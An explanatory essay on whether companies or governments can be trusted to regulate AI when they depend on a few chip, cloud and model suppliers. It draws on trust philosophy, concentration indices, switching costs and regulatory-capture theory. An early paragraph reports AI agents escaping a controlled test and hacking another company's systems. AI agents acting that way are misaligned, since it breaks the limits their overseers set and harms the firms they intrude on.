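# Can companies or states be trusted to regulate AI when they depend on monopoly platforms?

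## What trusting a regulator means

AI regulation means setting rules on what AI developers may build, release and sell, then checking and enforcing them. The companies themselves or the state could do that work, but both rely on a few firms that supply most of the advanced chips, cloud computing and leading models on which AI runs. A platform is a product or service that many others build on. It becomes a monopoly platform, in a loose sense of "monopoly", when one firm or a very few run it and its users could replace it only slowly and at high cost. A company or state depends on a supplier when ending the relationship would hurt it more than the supplier. The question is whether companies or governments in that position can still regulate AI in the public's interest. People have long asked similar questions about regulators, but the AI industry is unusually concentrated.

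The question of trust became pressing in the United States in September 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In a later Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, with a margin of error of three points, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, as Lange (2026) reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Many doubted that the companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Nine days after the poll closed, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord instead. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work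 as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). People disagree about what counts as independent. Two weeks before the accord, Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, described critics who distrust AI safety organisations that employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the models they study.

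Americans do not expect much of their government either. Two-thirds told CBS News that US policy certainly or probably will not ensure that people use AI appropriately. But when asked to choose, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24% in the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Suspicion of the companies' motives may explain part of that gap. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of adults said that industry-drafted rules are mainly there to benefit the companies, while 9% said they are mainly there to protect the public.

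### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Polls can show whom people prefer as a regulator, but they are a poor guide to who deserves the job. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill said that a sensible reply to the question "Do you trust fishmongers?" would be "To do what?" She might trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. O'Neill called the aim of more trust "stupid", since the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much of it. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, which means judging whether a given party is competent, honest and reliable in a given matter.

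Trusting someone also means counting on their goodwill, as Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In one of her examples, shoppers keep buying food from the only local shop after a poisoning scare, because they have no other and know that the shopkeeper fears for his profits. They rely on him, but they trust him only if they also count on his goodwill towards them. In another example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he never took the walk for their sake. Baier first defined trust as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will. In her later lectures, *Trust* (1991), she stressed that accepting this vulnerability allows the truster to let the other party decide how best to look after something, and to wait a while before asking for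 an account.

Regulators need that kind of latitude because no legislature can list in advance every behaviour that would make a future model too dangerous to release. Somebody has to use judgement, and the public can't check each decision as it happens.

It is awkward, though, to look for goodwill in an agency or a corporation. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), Russell Hardin offered an account of trust that doesn't require goodwill, which he called encapsulated interest. On this view, I trust you because you want our relationship to continue and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests into account. This account is easy to apply to institutions. In *Trust and interests* (2007), the political scientist Henry Farrell argued that powerful people mostly have little interest in behaving trustworthily toward weaker ones unless someone outside can punish them. A platform whose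 customers cannot leave has little to lose by disappointing them. By Hardin's logic, a regulator that needs a supplier's continued cooperation has a reason to take the supplier's interests into account, possibly a stronger one than it has to consider the public's.

In a passage that *Finding Trust in Government* quotes, Hardin called trust in government "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most people in a large modern society. If trust is a belief about what lies in the other party's interest, most citizens know far too little about officials to form it. Guido Möllering (2013) replied in *Trust without knowledge?* that this was overstated, and that some of Hardin's assumptions could be studied as a matter of trust in a system. The dispute matters less if the question is whether a regulator is trustworthy, because auditors, courts and journalists can examine whether an agency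 is fit for its task even if the average citizen never forms a view of it.

### Three conditions for a trustworthy regulator

Baier analysed trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with C, as parents trust a babysitter with a child. B needs goodwill and competence. Trust in a regulator has a fourth part, because the public trusts it to protect public safety against a company that may resist. Goodwill and competence are then not enough. In her lectures, Baier describes a trust exercise in which a patient lets herself fall into the arms of a fellow patient who says "Trust me!" and may mean it, but is too weak to hold her.

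A trustworthy regulator has to aim to serve the public, know enough to do so, and be able to act against the party it regulates. For example, an agency that decides whether a company may release a new AI model has to be able to refuse.

- **Aims.** The agency has excellent engineers and full legal power to block a release. Its director hopes to work for the company next year, and approves a model that the engineers consider unsafe.
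- **Knowledge.** The director is honest and the legal power is real, but nobody on the staff can run the safety tests. They read the company's own summary, find nothing alarming in it and approve.
- **Power to act.** Honest, capable staff find a serious danger. The same company's models run the government's tax and benefit systems, the company could withdraw them, and the cabinet tells the agency to let the release go ahead.

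The company gets its release each time, but a regulator's aims can also go wrong in ways the company dislikes. Baier describes a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. Even if she means well, she goes beyond what the parents entrusted to her. An agency that held up a release to punish a company for criticising the president would overstep in a similar way, but without good intentions.

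Outsiders need evidence that a regulator meets the conditions, and O'Neill suggests looking for parties who make themselves vulnerable. She trusts the shop that sells her socks because it takes them back without asking questions. By that standard, a company gives better evidence of good faith by accepting an auditor who can publish a damaging finding without its consent than by using one it picks, pays and can dismiss. O'Neill also warns that systems of accountability can defeat their own purpose, citing a midwife who told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby.

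### Ethical ends and legitimate procedures

The first condition assumes that people can say what the public ends are. They broadly agree on some of them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten US adults told AP-NORC pollsters it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But these ends can conflict. When the Reuters/Ipsos pollsters asked people to choose between safe and responsible development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. A regulator that delays a model for six months of testing serves the larger group over the smaller, and the smaller group is not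 necessarily making an ethical mistake.

"Ethical ends" can therefore mean two things. One is an outcome that is good by some standard, such as fewer people harmed or more people cured. The other is an end chosen through a legitimate procedure, in which the people affected have a say, hear the reasons, and can challenge or reverse the result. Either can easily occur without the other. A company that quietly withholds a dangerous model produces a good outcome, but nobody outside the company took part in the decision, and its managers may soon change their minds. A parliament that holds open hearings and then passes a law that proves too weak has followed a legitimate procedure but failed to produce a good outcome.

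When people disagree about outcomes, the procedural meaning of trust is more workable, though it has limits. A majority can vote to mistreat a minority, so basic rights have to constrain the results, and people abroad who are affected by American rules have no vote on them. The procedural test also makes misconduct easier to find. Critics can rarely prove that a rule is worse for the public than some alternative, but they can often find out who wrote it, who attended the meetings and whether anybody gave reasons. Informal rules do badly on this test. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) warns that agencies become less transparent and less accountable to voters when they replace formal rulemaking with guidance documents and informal enforcement. A voluntary accord between a president and a group of chief executives is open to the same criticism.

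### Being at another's mercy

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, think something is wrong when a company has a hold over a government, even if the company never misuses it. Their standard example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is a well-meaning slave master who may whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, those slaves have a good deal of it, which strikes many readers as absurd. Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, instead defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other", and calls the opposite condition domination. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he gave the example of the American colonies in the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed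 the hated Stamp Act but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished, so the colonists were still subject to its will.

The argument is about persons, so applying it to agencies takes an extra step. If a supplier could overrule the regulator by threatening to leave, citizens live under rules that hold only as long as the supplier allows, even if it never makes the threat. The company's good conduct so far doesn't change this. The same reasoning supports protecting companies, since a firm that officials can ruin at their discretion is at their mercy too.

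Critics reply that the test condemns too much, because enough of your neighbours acting together could ruin you, and no constitution can make that impossible. If the mere possibility of harm counts as domination, everyone is always dominated, and the word no longer distinguishes a monopoly supplier from an ordinary crowd. One answer is to treat domination as a matter of degree, as contemporary republicans do according to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026). The questions are then how easily the supplier could do harm, what it would lose by doing so, and who could stop it. This makes the argument usable but somewhat weaker, because an ordinary risk assessment would cover largely the same questions. The argument still shows that a supplier's good record cannot settle them.

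### Self-regulation, co-regulation and public regulation

In self-regulation, companies set and enforce their own rules, alone or as a group. The September accord is self-regulation because it is voluntary, even though it carries a presidential signature. In co-regulation, a public authority sets the goals, and companies or private bodies write or check the detailed rules. The European Union's AI Act works partly this way, because legislators set the requirements for high-risk systems and left much of the technical detail to standards bodies. In public regulation, a public authority writes and enforces the rules.

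Each form of regulation has a different weakness. A company that regulates itself knows its own models better than anyone else and can stop a release with one decision, but it may not put the public interest first. A public agency has a better claim to act in the public interest, but it may lack the knowledge or the power to do so. Under co-regulation, the regulator relies on the industry's knowledge and also takes on some of its view of which rules are reasonable.

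Dickinson would avoid most of this by passing few AI-specific rules and leaving courts to apply the general law on fraud, contracts and harm. It is harder for an industry to win over judges than a specialised agency. But courts mostly act after the damage is done, and a judge who needs evidence about a model's inner workings has to get much of it from the company.

### Capture and dependence

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Capture changes a regulator's aims, while dependence can leave those aims unchanged but take away the ability to act on them. An official whom nobody has lobbied or offered a job may want to block a model and understand exactly why it is dangerous, yet hold back because her government could not pay pensions next month without the company that made it.

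One way to distinguish capture from dependence is to consider what would happen if honest newcomers replaced everyone at the agency overnight. If the problem was capture, the agency's decisions would change, at least until the industry influenced the new staff. If it was dependence, the newcomers would probably decide as their predecessors did, because they would have the same supplier and face the same expense in leaving it. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Limits on lobbying and on the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate, don't provide a second supplier. Nor would a second supplier correct the aims of a captured official.

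Real agencies can suffer from both, and one can lead to the other. Dickinson quotes the observation that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively "even if they wanted to", which is one reason they turn to the industry's experts for guidance. That reliance gives the industry influence over even an honest regulator. Whichever problem came first, outsiders see much the same result, either a weak rule or a strong one that nobody enforces. A lenient decision is therefore poor evidence of capture until one knows what the officials wanted and what else they could have done.

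## Who depends on whom in the AI supply chain

An official who wants to defy a supplier needs another one to buy from, and her options vary widely along the AI supply chain. Specialised machines make the chips that fill data centres, and cloud companies rent out the computing power. Developers use it to train and run models, which reach the public through office software, search engines and phones.

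### From chip-making machines to users

Near the start of the chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet scanners that print the most advanced chips, according to a survey of market shares at every step by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of those chips, could not replace the machines. But ASML sells them to only a handful of manufacturers and would suffer badly if TSMC stopped buying. ASML's 100% market share therefore doesn't show which company depends on the other, if dependence means having more to lose from a break.

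Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computing. It designs them but relies on other companies to make them. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of the high-bandwidth memory. Cloud companies and AI developers need the finished chips. Google designs its own AI chips, which makes it less reliant on Nvidia but no less reliant on the firms that make and package chips.

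Amazon, Microsoft and Google, often called hyperscalers, lead the cloud computing market. In the third quarter of 2026 they held 26%, 19% and 16% of a worldwide market of $168 billion (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Alibaba and Oracle came next with 4% each. Most AI developers rent their computing power from companies like these, and so do banks, shops and public services.

Shares are harder to measure for the models themselves. Akimitsu uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models. In July 2026 the largest provider there had 19% of usage and no other reached 16%. These data are a weak proxy for the wider market because people use OpenRouter largely to swap models easily, so its customers are probably among the least tied to any one supplier. The data also exclude people who use the ChatGPT app on their phones.

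AI developers in turn need a route to users, which other companies often own. *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes Microsoft's business software as core to the IT of most British companies and the public sector. Microsoft can build its own AI assistant, Copilot, into programs that office workers already have open. The CMA has proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA impose special rules on the company. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the CMA wants to check whether customers can freely choose other AI tools. Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and says all its products are open to rivals' tools. The CMA is due to make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

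Governments appear in this chain mostly as buyers. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business ties from more than 13,000 public documents, then scored organisations by how near they were to the start of the chain. Among organisations with enough recorded ties, TSMC scored highest at 1.60. US federal agencies scored −0.70 and the US military −0.67, both among the lowest.

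### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities usually summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms more weight than their shares alone would.

For cloud computing, take the shares of 29%, 20% and 13% in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), which covers the third quarter of 2025:

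29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

The sum for the three leaders leaves out smaller firms, but these would add at most about 150 points, since none had more than about 4% of the market and together they held the remaining 38%. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 points, down from 2,500 in the 2010 version. By this measure the cloud is not highly concentrated, let alone a monopoly. With the 2026 shares, the sum for the same three firms drops to 1,293, mainly because Amazon lost share while Google gained it.

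Akimitsu scores every layer of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and finds that concentration rises steeply upstream. Dividing 10,000 by a layer's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is easier to picture.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage on OpenRouter | 19% (top firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
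| Cloud, worldwide, 2025 | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet scanners | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 (countries) |

These scores are not fully comparable, because the index for gallium counts countries and the others count firms. Counted by country, the developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, score about 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026, since nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Cobalt refining, another mineral market on Akimitsu's list, is not far above that at 6,241. The rise from cloud to packaging and scanners doesn't depend on whether the index counts countries or firms, because single firms dominate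 those steps.

Cen and colleagues count reported business relationships instead of sales and reach a similar ordering, with more concentration in computing hardware than in models. This support is modest because they began their search with 36 model providers and public documents leave out private deals.

Whether the cloud market counts as highly concentrated also depends on how it is defined. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) examined basic computing and storage in the UK and the European Economic Area, where Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% and Google had 5–10%. At the bottom of those ranges, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index is 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825, just over the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. At the top, it is 3,300. British customers therefore face a highly concentrated market by that standard, even though the worldwide figure is below the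 threshold.

Concentration can do harm by raising prices or by cutting off supply. Akimitsu shows that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1% times the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only about 0.1%. But without gallium, a chip maker can't make the chip at all. China restricted gallium exports in 2023 and banned them to the United States in 2024. Similarly, British customers spent £10.5 billion on the cloud in 2024, a small sum compared with the value of the services that would stop without it.

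Akimitsu concludes that the competitive risk is greatest upstream, but a regulator isn't necessarily most exposed there. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, the ones already in data centres would keep working for years, whereas a ministry's systems would stop the day a cloud company closed its account. The harm would depend less on market shares than on how quickly the ministry could move its systems elsewhere.

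### What makes a supplier hard to leave

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1% of British cloud customers change provider in a given year. Some may stay because they are satisfied, but many told the CMA that the costs of moving, or of using several clouds at once, outweigh the benefits. Amazon and Microsoft had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which is hard to do when customers can easily leave.

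The cost of switching has several parts. Suppose a government agency has built its benefit payments on one company's cloud:

- **Transfer fees.** Cloud companies have traditionally charged customers for moving data out. The fees weigh most on small customers and on those who store a lot of data relative to what they spend, as a benefits agency might.
- **Proprietary tools.** The agency's programs call on databases and security features that work differently on a rival's cloud, or don't exist there. Engineers have to rewrite and retest the programs, probably while the old system keeps paying people.
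- **Staff skills.** The people who run the system know one company's products. The agency has to retrain them or hire others.
- **Software licences.** Some of Microsoft's software costs more to run on a rival's cloud. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for it wholesale than some of its own cloud customers paid at retail.

Many large customers also get discounts for committing to spend a certain amount. The CMA concluded that these discounts do not harm competition in their current form, because rivals can profitably match them. That finding concerns the market as a whole, though, and an agency that leaves two years into a five-year commitment may still have to pay for computing it no longer uses.

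Market shares can change even when few customers switch providers. Google's share of the cloud market rose by three points in a year, but the market had doubled in two years. In a market growing that fast, a provider can gain share by winning new work, without persuading regulators and ministries to move the many old systems they run.

Switching cloud providers is getting somewhat easier. Amazon and Microsoft agreed in March 2026 to drop the transfer fee for UK customers who change provider, and have since connected their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work "at least to a degree". In October the regulator wanted both firms to simplify managing logins and moving systems across clouds, Stanciuc reported. Proprietary tools and staff skills look like larger obstacles than the fees, so dropping the fees may not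 noticeably raise the share of customers who switch.

A customer that only sends text to a model and receives text back can switch models more easily than clouds. Switching models gets harder as an organisation builds more around one of them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points to customers who have adapted their data, workflows and security processes to one company's products.

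### Why large firms have an advantage

Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a hundred million. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that will be out of date in a year, and that serving each customer costs another $20. With 10 million customers, it has to charge each one $120 to break even. A rival with the same costs and 100 million customers breaks even at $30, so it can undercut the smaller developer and still make money.

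In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that economies of scale like this one could make the market for models more concentrated over time. They also point to economies of scope, because one training run produces a model that can be sold in many markets, whether to write code, draft letters or summarise court rulings. They warn that the market could tip towards one or a few firms once a lead becomes self-reinforcing, and that companies that own several layers of the chain could favour their own products. Marciniak describes how a lead can grow as computing power makes models better, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more computing power.

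Korinek and Vipra also describe fierce competition among the leading developers, which the same costs help to explain. Models become outdated quickly, so the $1 billion a leader spent last year does little to protect its position, and each new generation gives rivals that can raise the money another chance to catch up. This favours developers that are rich or have rich backers.

Data centres age more slowly. Much of the money spent on one can't be recovered if the business fails. The CMA found that larger cloud companies have lower average costs and that customers prefer a wide range of services, which a newcomer can't offer right away.

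### Suppliers that are also investors

Frontier developers often get their money from the firms that sell them computing power. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, reported on three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had acquired stakes or rights to a share of revenue, along with varying rights to consultation, some control, or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could raise developers' costs of changing supplier and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others can't get.

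Later deals have been much larger. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which committed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to documents that Cen and colleagues collected. That is nearly two years of revenue for Microsoft's cloud business at its current rate. OpenAI needs the computing power, and Microsoft would have a serious problem if OpenAI could not pay. Chip companies have similar ties to AI developers. Nvidia invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Colossus system ran on 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. ASML bought about 11% of the French developer Mistral.

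Some of the investment is circular. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which buys computing from Microsoft. Circular deals aren't necessarily improper, but they make it harder to tell how much of a company's revenue comes from independent demand. The announced size of a deal can also mislead. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but by February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive was calling that figure "never a commitment", and another report put the likely deal at about $20 billion.

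These ties affect whether a developer can restrain itself. A developer that withholds a model it considers dangerous may reduce the income of a company that owns part of it and supplies its computing power. That investor has some reason to want caution, because it would also lose money if a model caused a disaster, but the sales lost by withholding a model are certain and immediate. It helps to have more than one backer, as Anthropic does with Amazon and Google. By April 2026, press reports described Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as no longer exclusive.

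### Where competition is growing

A customer dissatisfied with one frontier model can switch to several others. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample, and American organisations released 68. The concentration index, based on each developer's share of these models, was only about 490, roughly what twenty equal-sized firms would produce. The index weights every model equally, however many people use it, so it is a better measure of how many organisations can build frontier models than of who dominates their use.

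Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, compared with 33% for models from American developers. Their share of the whole market is probably much lower, because OpenRouter attracts people who shop around. Even so, customers can credibly threaten to switch to them. Unlike a rival's paid service, a model that an agency has downloaded and runs on its own machines can't be withdrawn.

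An agency that runs an open-weight model on Amazon's cloud no longer needs the developer to run it, but it still depends on Amazon. If the agency buys its own hardware instead, it will probably buy Nvidia's. Marciniak warns that competing models may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier, so an agency with many models to choose from can still depend on a few companies.

New firms have entered the cloud market too. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, had 3% of the market in the third quarter, and Anthropic and the specialist provider CoreWeave had 2% each. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told Haranas that many newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation.

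It's unclear whether the wider industry is becoming more concentrated. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is, because the most connected tenth of companies account for a growing share of recorded business ties. But they also report a rise in the effective number of equal-sized companies, which normally means that concentration is falling. Both can happen at once when many small companies join a network whose largest members keep making deals.

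## How regulatory capture works

Firms in a concentrated industry can organise more easily than firms in a crowded one, which helps them in politics as well as in the market. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a proposed rule would cost 50 million people $1 each and give one firm $50 million. The firm can spend $5 million on lawyers and lobbyists and still gain $45 million if it wins. The 50 million people could outspend it by giving 20 cents each, but none of them has much reason to. One person's 20 cents won't change the outcome, and if the others defeat the rule, she saves her dollar whether or not she gave. Most people will never hear of the rule, because finding out about it would take more than a dollar's worth of their time.

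The rule could pass even if it made society poorer overall. If it cost each person $2 and gave the firm the same $50 million, society would lose a net $50 million, but hardly anyone would have much more reason to fight it. The firm's advantage depends on few or no other firms sharing the gain. If 10,000 firms shared the $50 million, each would have only $5,000 at stake and would be tempted to let the others pay the lobbyists.

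### What industries want from the state

Economists used to see regulation mostly as a government remedy for monopoly, pollution and other market failures. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued instead that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though scholars now closely identify him with the idea.

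Stigler began from the state's power to compel people. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes (as butter producers would like to do with margarine) or fix prices. He thought industries would usually rather have protection from rivals than cash. American quotas on imported oil, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer it attracted.

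In return for these favours, the industry provides votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, fundraising and work for politicians' law firms. A representative who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, while the voters she has saved a few dollars each barely notice. Stigler guessed that more concentrated industries could put more resources into lobbying for such favours. If he was right, the largest chip and cloud companies should be formidable lobbyists.

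Stigler's evidence was thin. In one test, he looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear, and where the roads were good. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But a state with poor roads has an obvious public reason to keep heavy trucks off them. He also expected larger and more urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates in that test were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust".

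### Why capture is usually partial

Stigler noticed that politics reduces an industry's gains. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have political influence too. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, made such compromises central to the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, politicians want to stay in office, so they weigh the support they gain from an industry against the votes they lose among its customers.

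Suppose a regulated price can rise in steps of $1. The first step adds $19 million to the industry's profits, and each further step adds $2 million less than the one before, because customers buy less as the price rises. The tenth step adds only $1 million and brings the total gain to its maximum of $100 million. Suppose also that the politician who controls the price gains 1,000 votes for each extra $1 million in profit and loses 8,000 votes for each $1 increase in the price. She will allow six steps, because the sixth gains her 9,000 votes and loses her 8,000, while the seventh would gain her only 7,000. The industry's profits therefore rise by $84 million.

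If a scandal made customers angrier, so that each step lost 16,000 votes, the politician would stop after two steps and the industry would get $36 million. The degree of capture in this model therefore depends partly on how closely the public is watching.

### Paying an agency to keep quiet

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole moved the focus from politicians to agencies in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). Agencies are useful because they find out things the public doesn't know, and a firm may want them to keep that information secret. Their model has three parties: the firm, the agency that supervises it, and Congress, which acts for the public and sets the terms for the other two.

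Suppose the government hires a firm to run a service. The firm knows whether the job will cost it 200 or 300, but Congress doesn't, so Congress offers a fixed price of 300 to be sure of getting the service. If the true cost is 200, the firm makes a rent of 100, which is profit it gets only because Congress doesn't know the cost. The agency then investigates and sometimes finds proof that the cost is 200. It can hide this proof but can't forge it. If it reports the proof, Congress cuts the price to 200 and the firm loses its rent.

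The firm would pay up to 100 for the agency's silence. It can't safely hand over cash, so it has to reward the officials in a roundabout way, perhaps with well-paid jobs later, and some of the value disappears in the process. If a fifth disappears, the officials receive at most:

0.8 × 100 = 80

Congress can outbid the firm by offering the agency rewards worth at least 80, such as bonuses or promotions, for an honest report. It then spends 80 to recover the rent of 100.

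Congress can also reduce the rent at stake. Suppose it offers the firm 150 plus half of its actual costs. A firm with costs of 300 receives 150 + 150 = 300 and breaks even. A firm with costs of 200 receives 150 + 100 = 250, so its rent is 50 instead of 100. Silence is now worth at most 0.8 × 50 = 40 to the officials, so Congress can keep them honest for half as much. But the firm has less reason to be efficient, because it now keeps only 50 cents of each dollar it saves instead of the whole dollar it kept under the fixed price. Laffont and Tirole concluded that a government worried about capture should accept some of this inefficiency to reduce firms' incentive to buy off its agencies.

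An AI regulator might discover that a model fails a safety test rather than that a service is cheap to run. The firm would stand to lose the profit from releasing the model, but the same calculation would apply.

Firms can make threats as well as offers. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points to models in which an industry deters a well-meaning regulator by threatening political or legal retaliation. If reporting honestly would leave the officials a further 30 worse off, Congress would have to make an honest report worth 110 to them. Dependence on a supplier could also raise that figure without any threat, if the officials expect their own work to suffer when the firm does.

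Carpenter and Moss object that the mathematical work on capture, including Laffont and Tirole's, lacks empirical tests and applies poorly to the kinds of capture that matter most in public debate. But the work does help explain why expertise isn't enough to make an agency trustworthy, because a firm will pay more to hide what the agency can uncover when those facts are more damaging.

### Capture without bribes

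In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank for charging credit card late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant Citibank's late fees had to follow only the rules of South Dakota, where the bank had put its credit card business because the state's rules suited it. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

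The law professor James Kwak tells this story in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) to ask why regulators in the years before the 2008 crisis so often came to hold beliefs that suited the banks. He doesn't accuse anyone of taking a bribe. The officials could have sincerely believed that banks would offer cheaper credit if they didn't have to follow fifty different sets of limits on fees.

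His answer is cultural capture, in which an industry gets its way by shaping how regulators see the world. In his account, quoted in the online magazine ProMarket, regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, as a former banker might see other bankers. They also defer to people of higher social or intellectual status, and they listen to people they know. A bank supervisor may meet bankers every week and have friends among them, but never meet a borrower who can't pay her late fees.

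Such influence is difficult to measure, as Kwak "completely" conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). Regulatory decisions have too many causes, and nobody collects data on social ties such as whose children go to school together. In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (2014), Veltrop and de Haan tried to measure this influence by surveying supervisors at two Dutch financial authorities. Those who had worked in the financial sector identified with it more, and those who identified with it more did worse at their supervisory tasks. This second association was weaker among supervisors who strongly identified with their own profession. The survey can't establish that identifying with the sector caused the poorer work, and poor work isn't always lenient work, but the findings support part of Kwak's account. About half of Dutch supervisors came from the industry, and the authorities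 couldn't easily hire only outsiders because they needed people who understood its products.

Companies can also overwhelm a regulator with information, which the law professor Wendy Wagner (2010) calls information capture. American agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider all of them, and a court may overturn the rule if they don't. Suppose a company submits 8,000 pages of technical analysis, and the agency's six engineers spend most of a year reviewing them. A consumer group with two employees can't keep up and drops out, leaving the agency to discuss the details with the company alone. This can happen even if every page is accurate and the agency is acting in good faith.

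*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), an early check on AI policy, found that businesses cited less evidence in their public comments than other groups did. But it compared comments of equal length, so the result does little to answer Wagner's worry about sheer volume.

### What would prove capture

Because a lenient decision proves little by itself, Carpenter and Moss set out three things that anyone alleging capture ought to show:

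1. What the public interest is, stated clearly enough that others could prove the claim wrong.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. That the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

The Smiley case doesn't meet this standard. The regulator did side with the bank, but people could reasonably disagree about whether cheaper credit was worth the higher fees. Kwak also accepts that the regulator may have reached its view simply by interpreting the statute. Cultural capture is especially hard to establish because the standard requires deliberate action. If a supervisor favours banks because she used to work at one, that counts as capture only if the banks set out to influence how she thinks.

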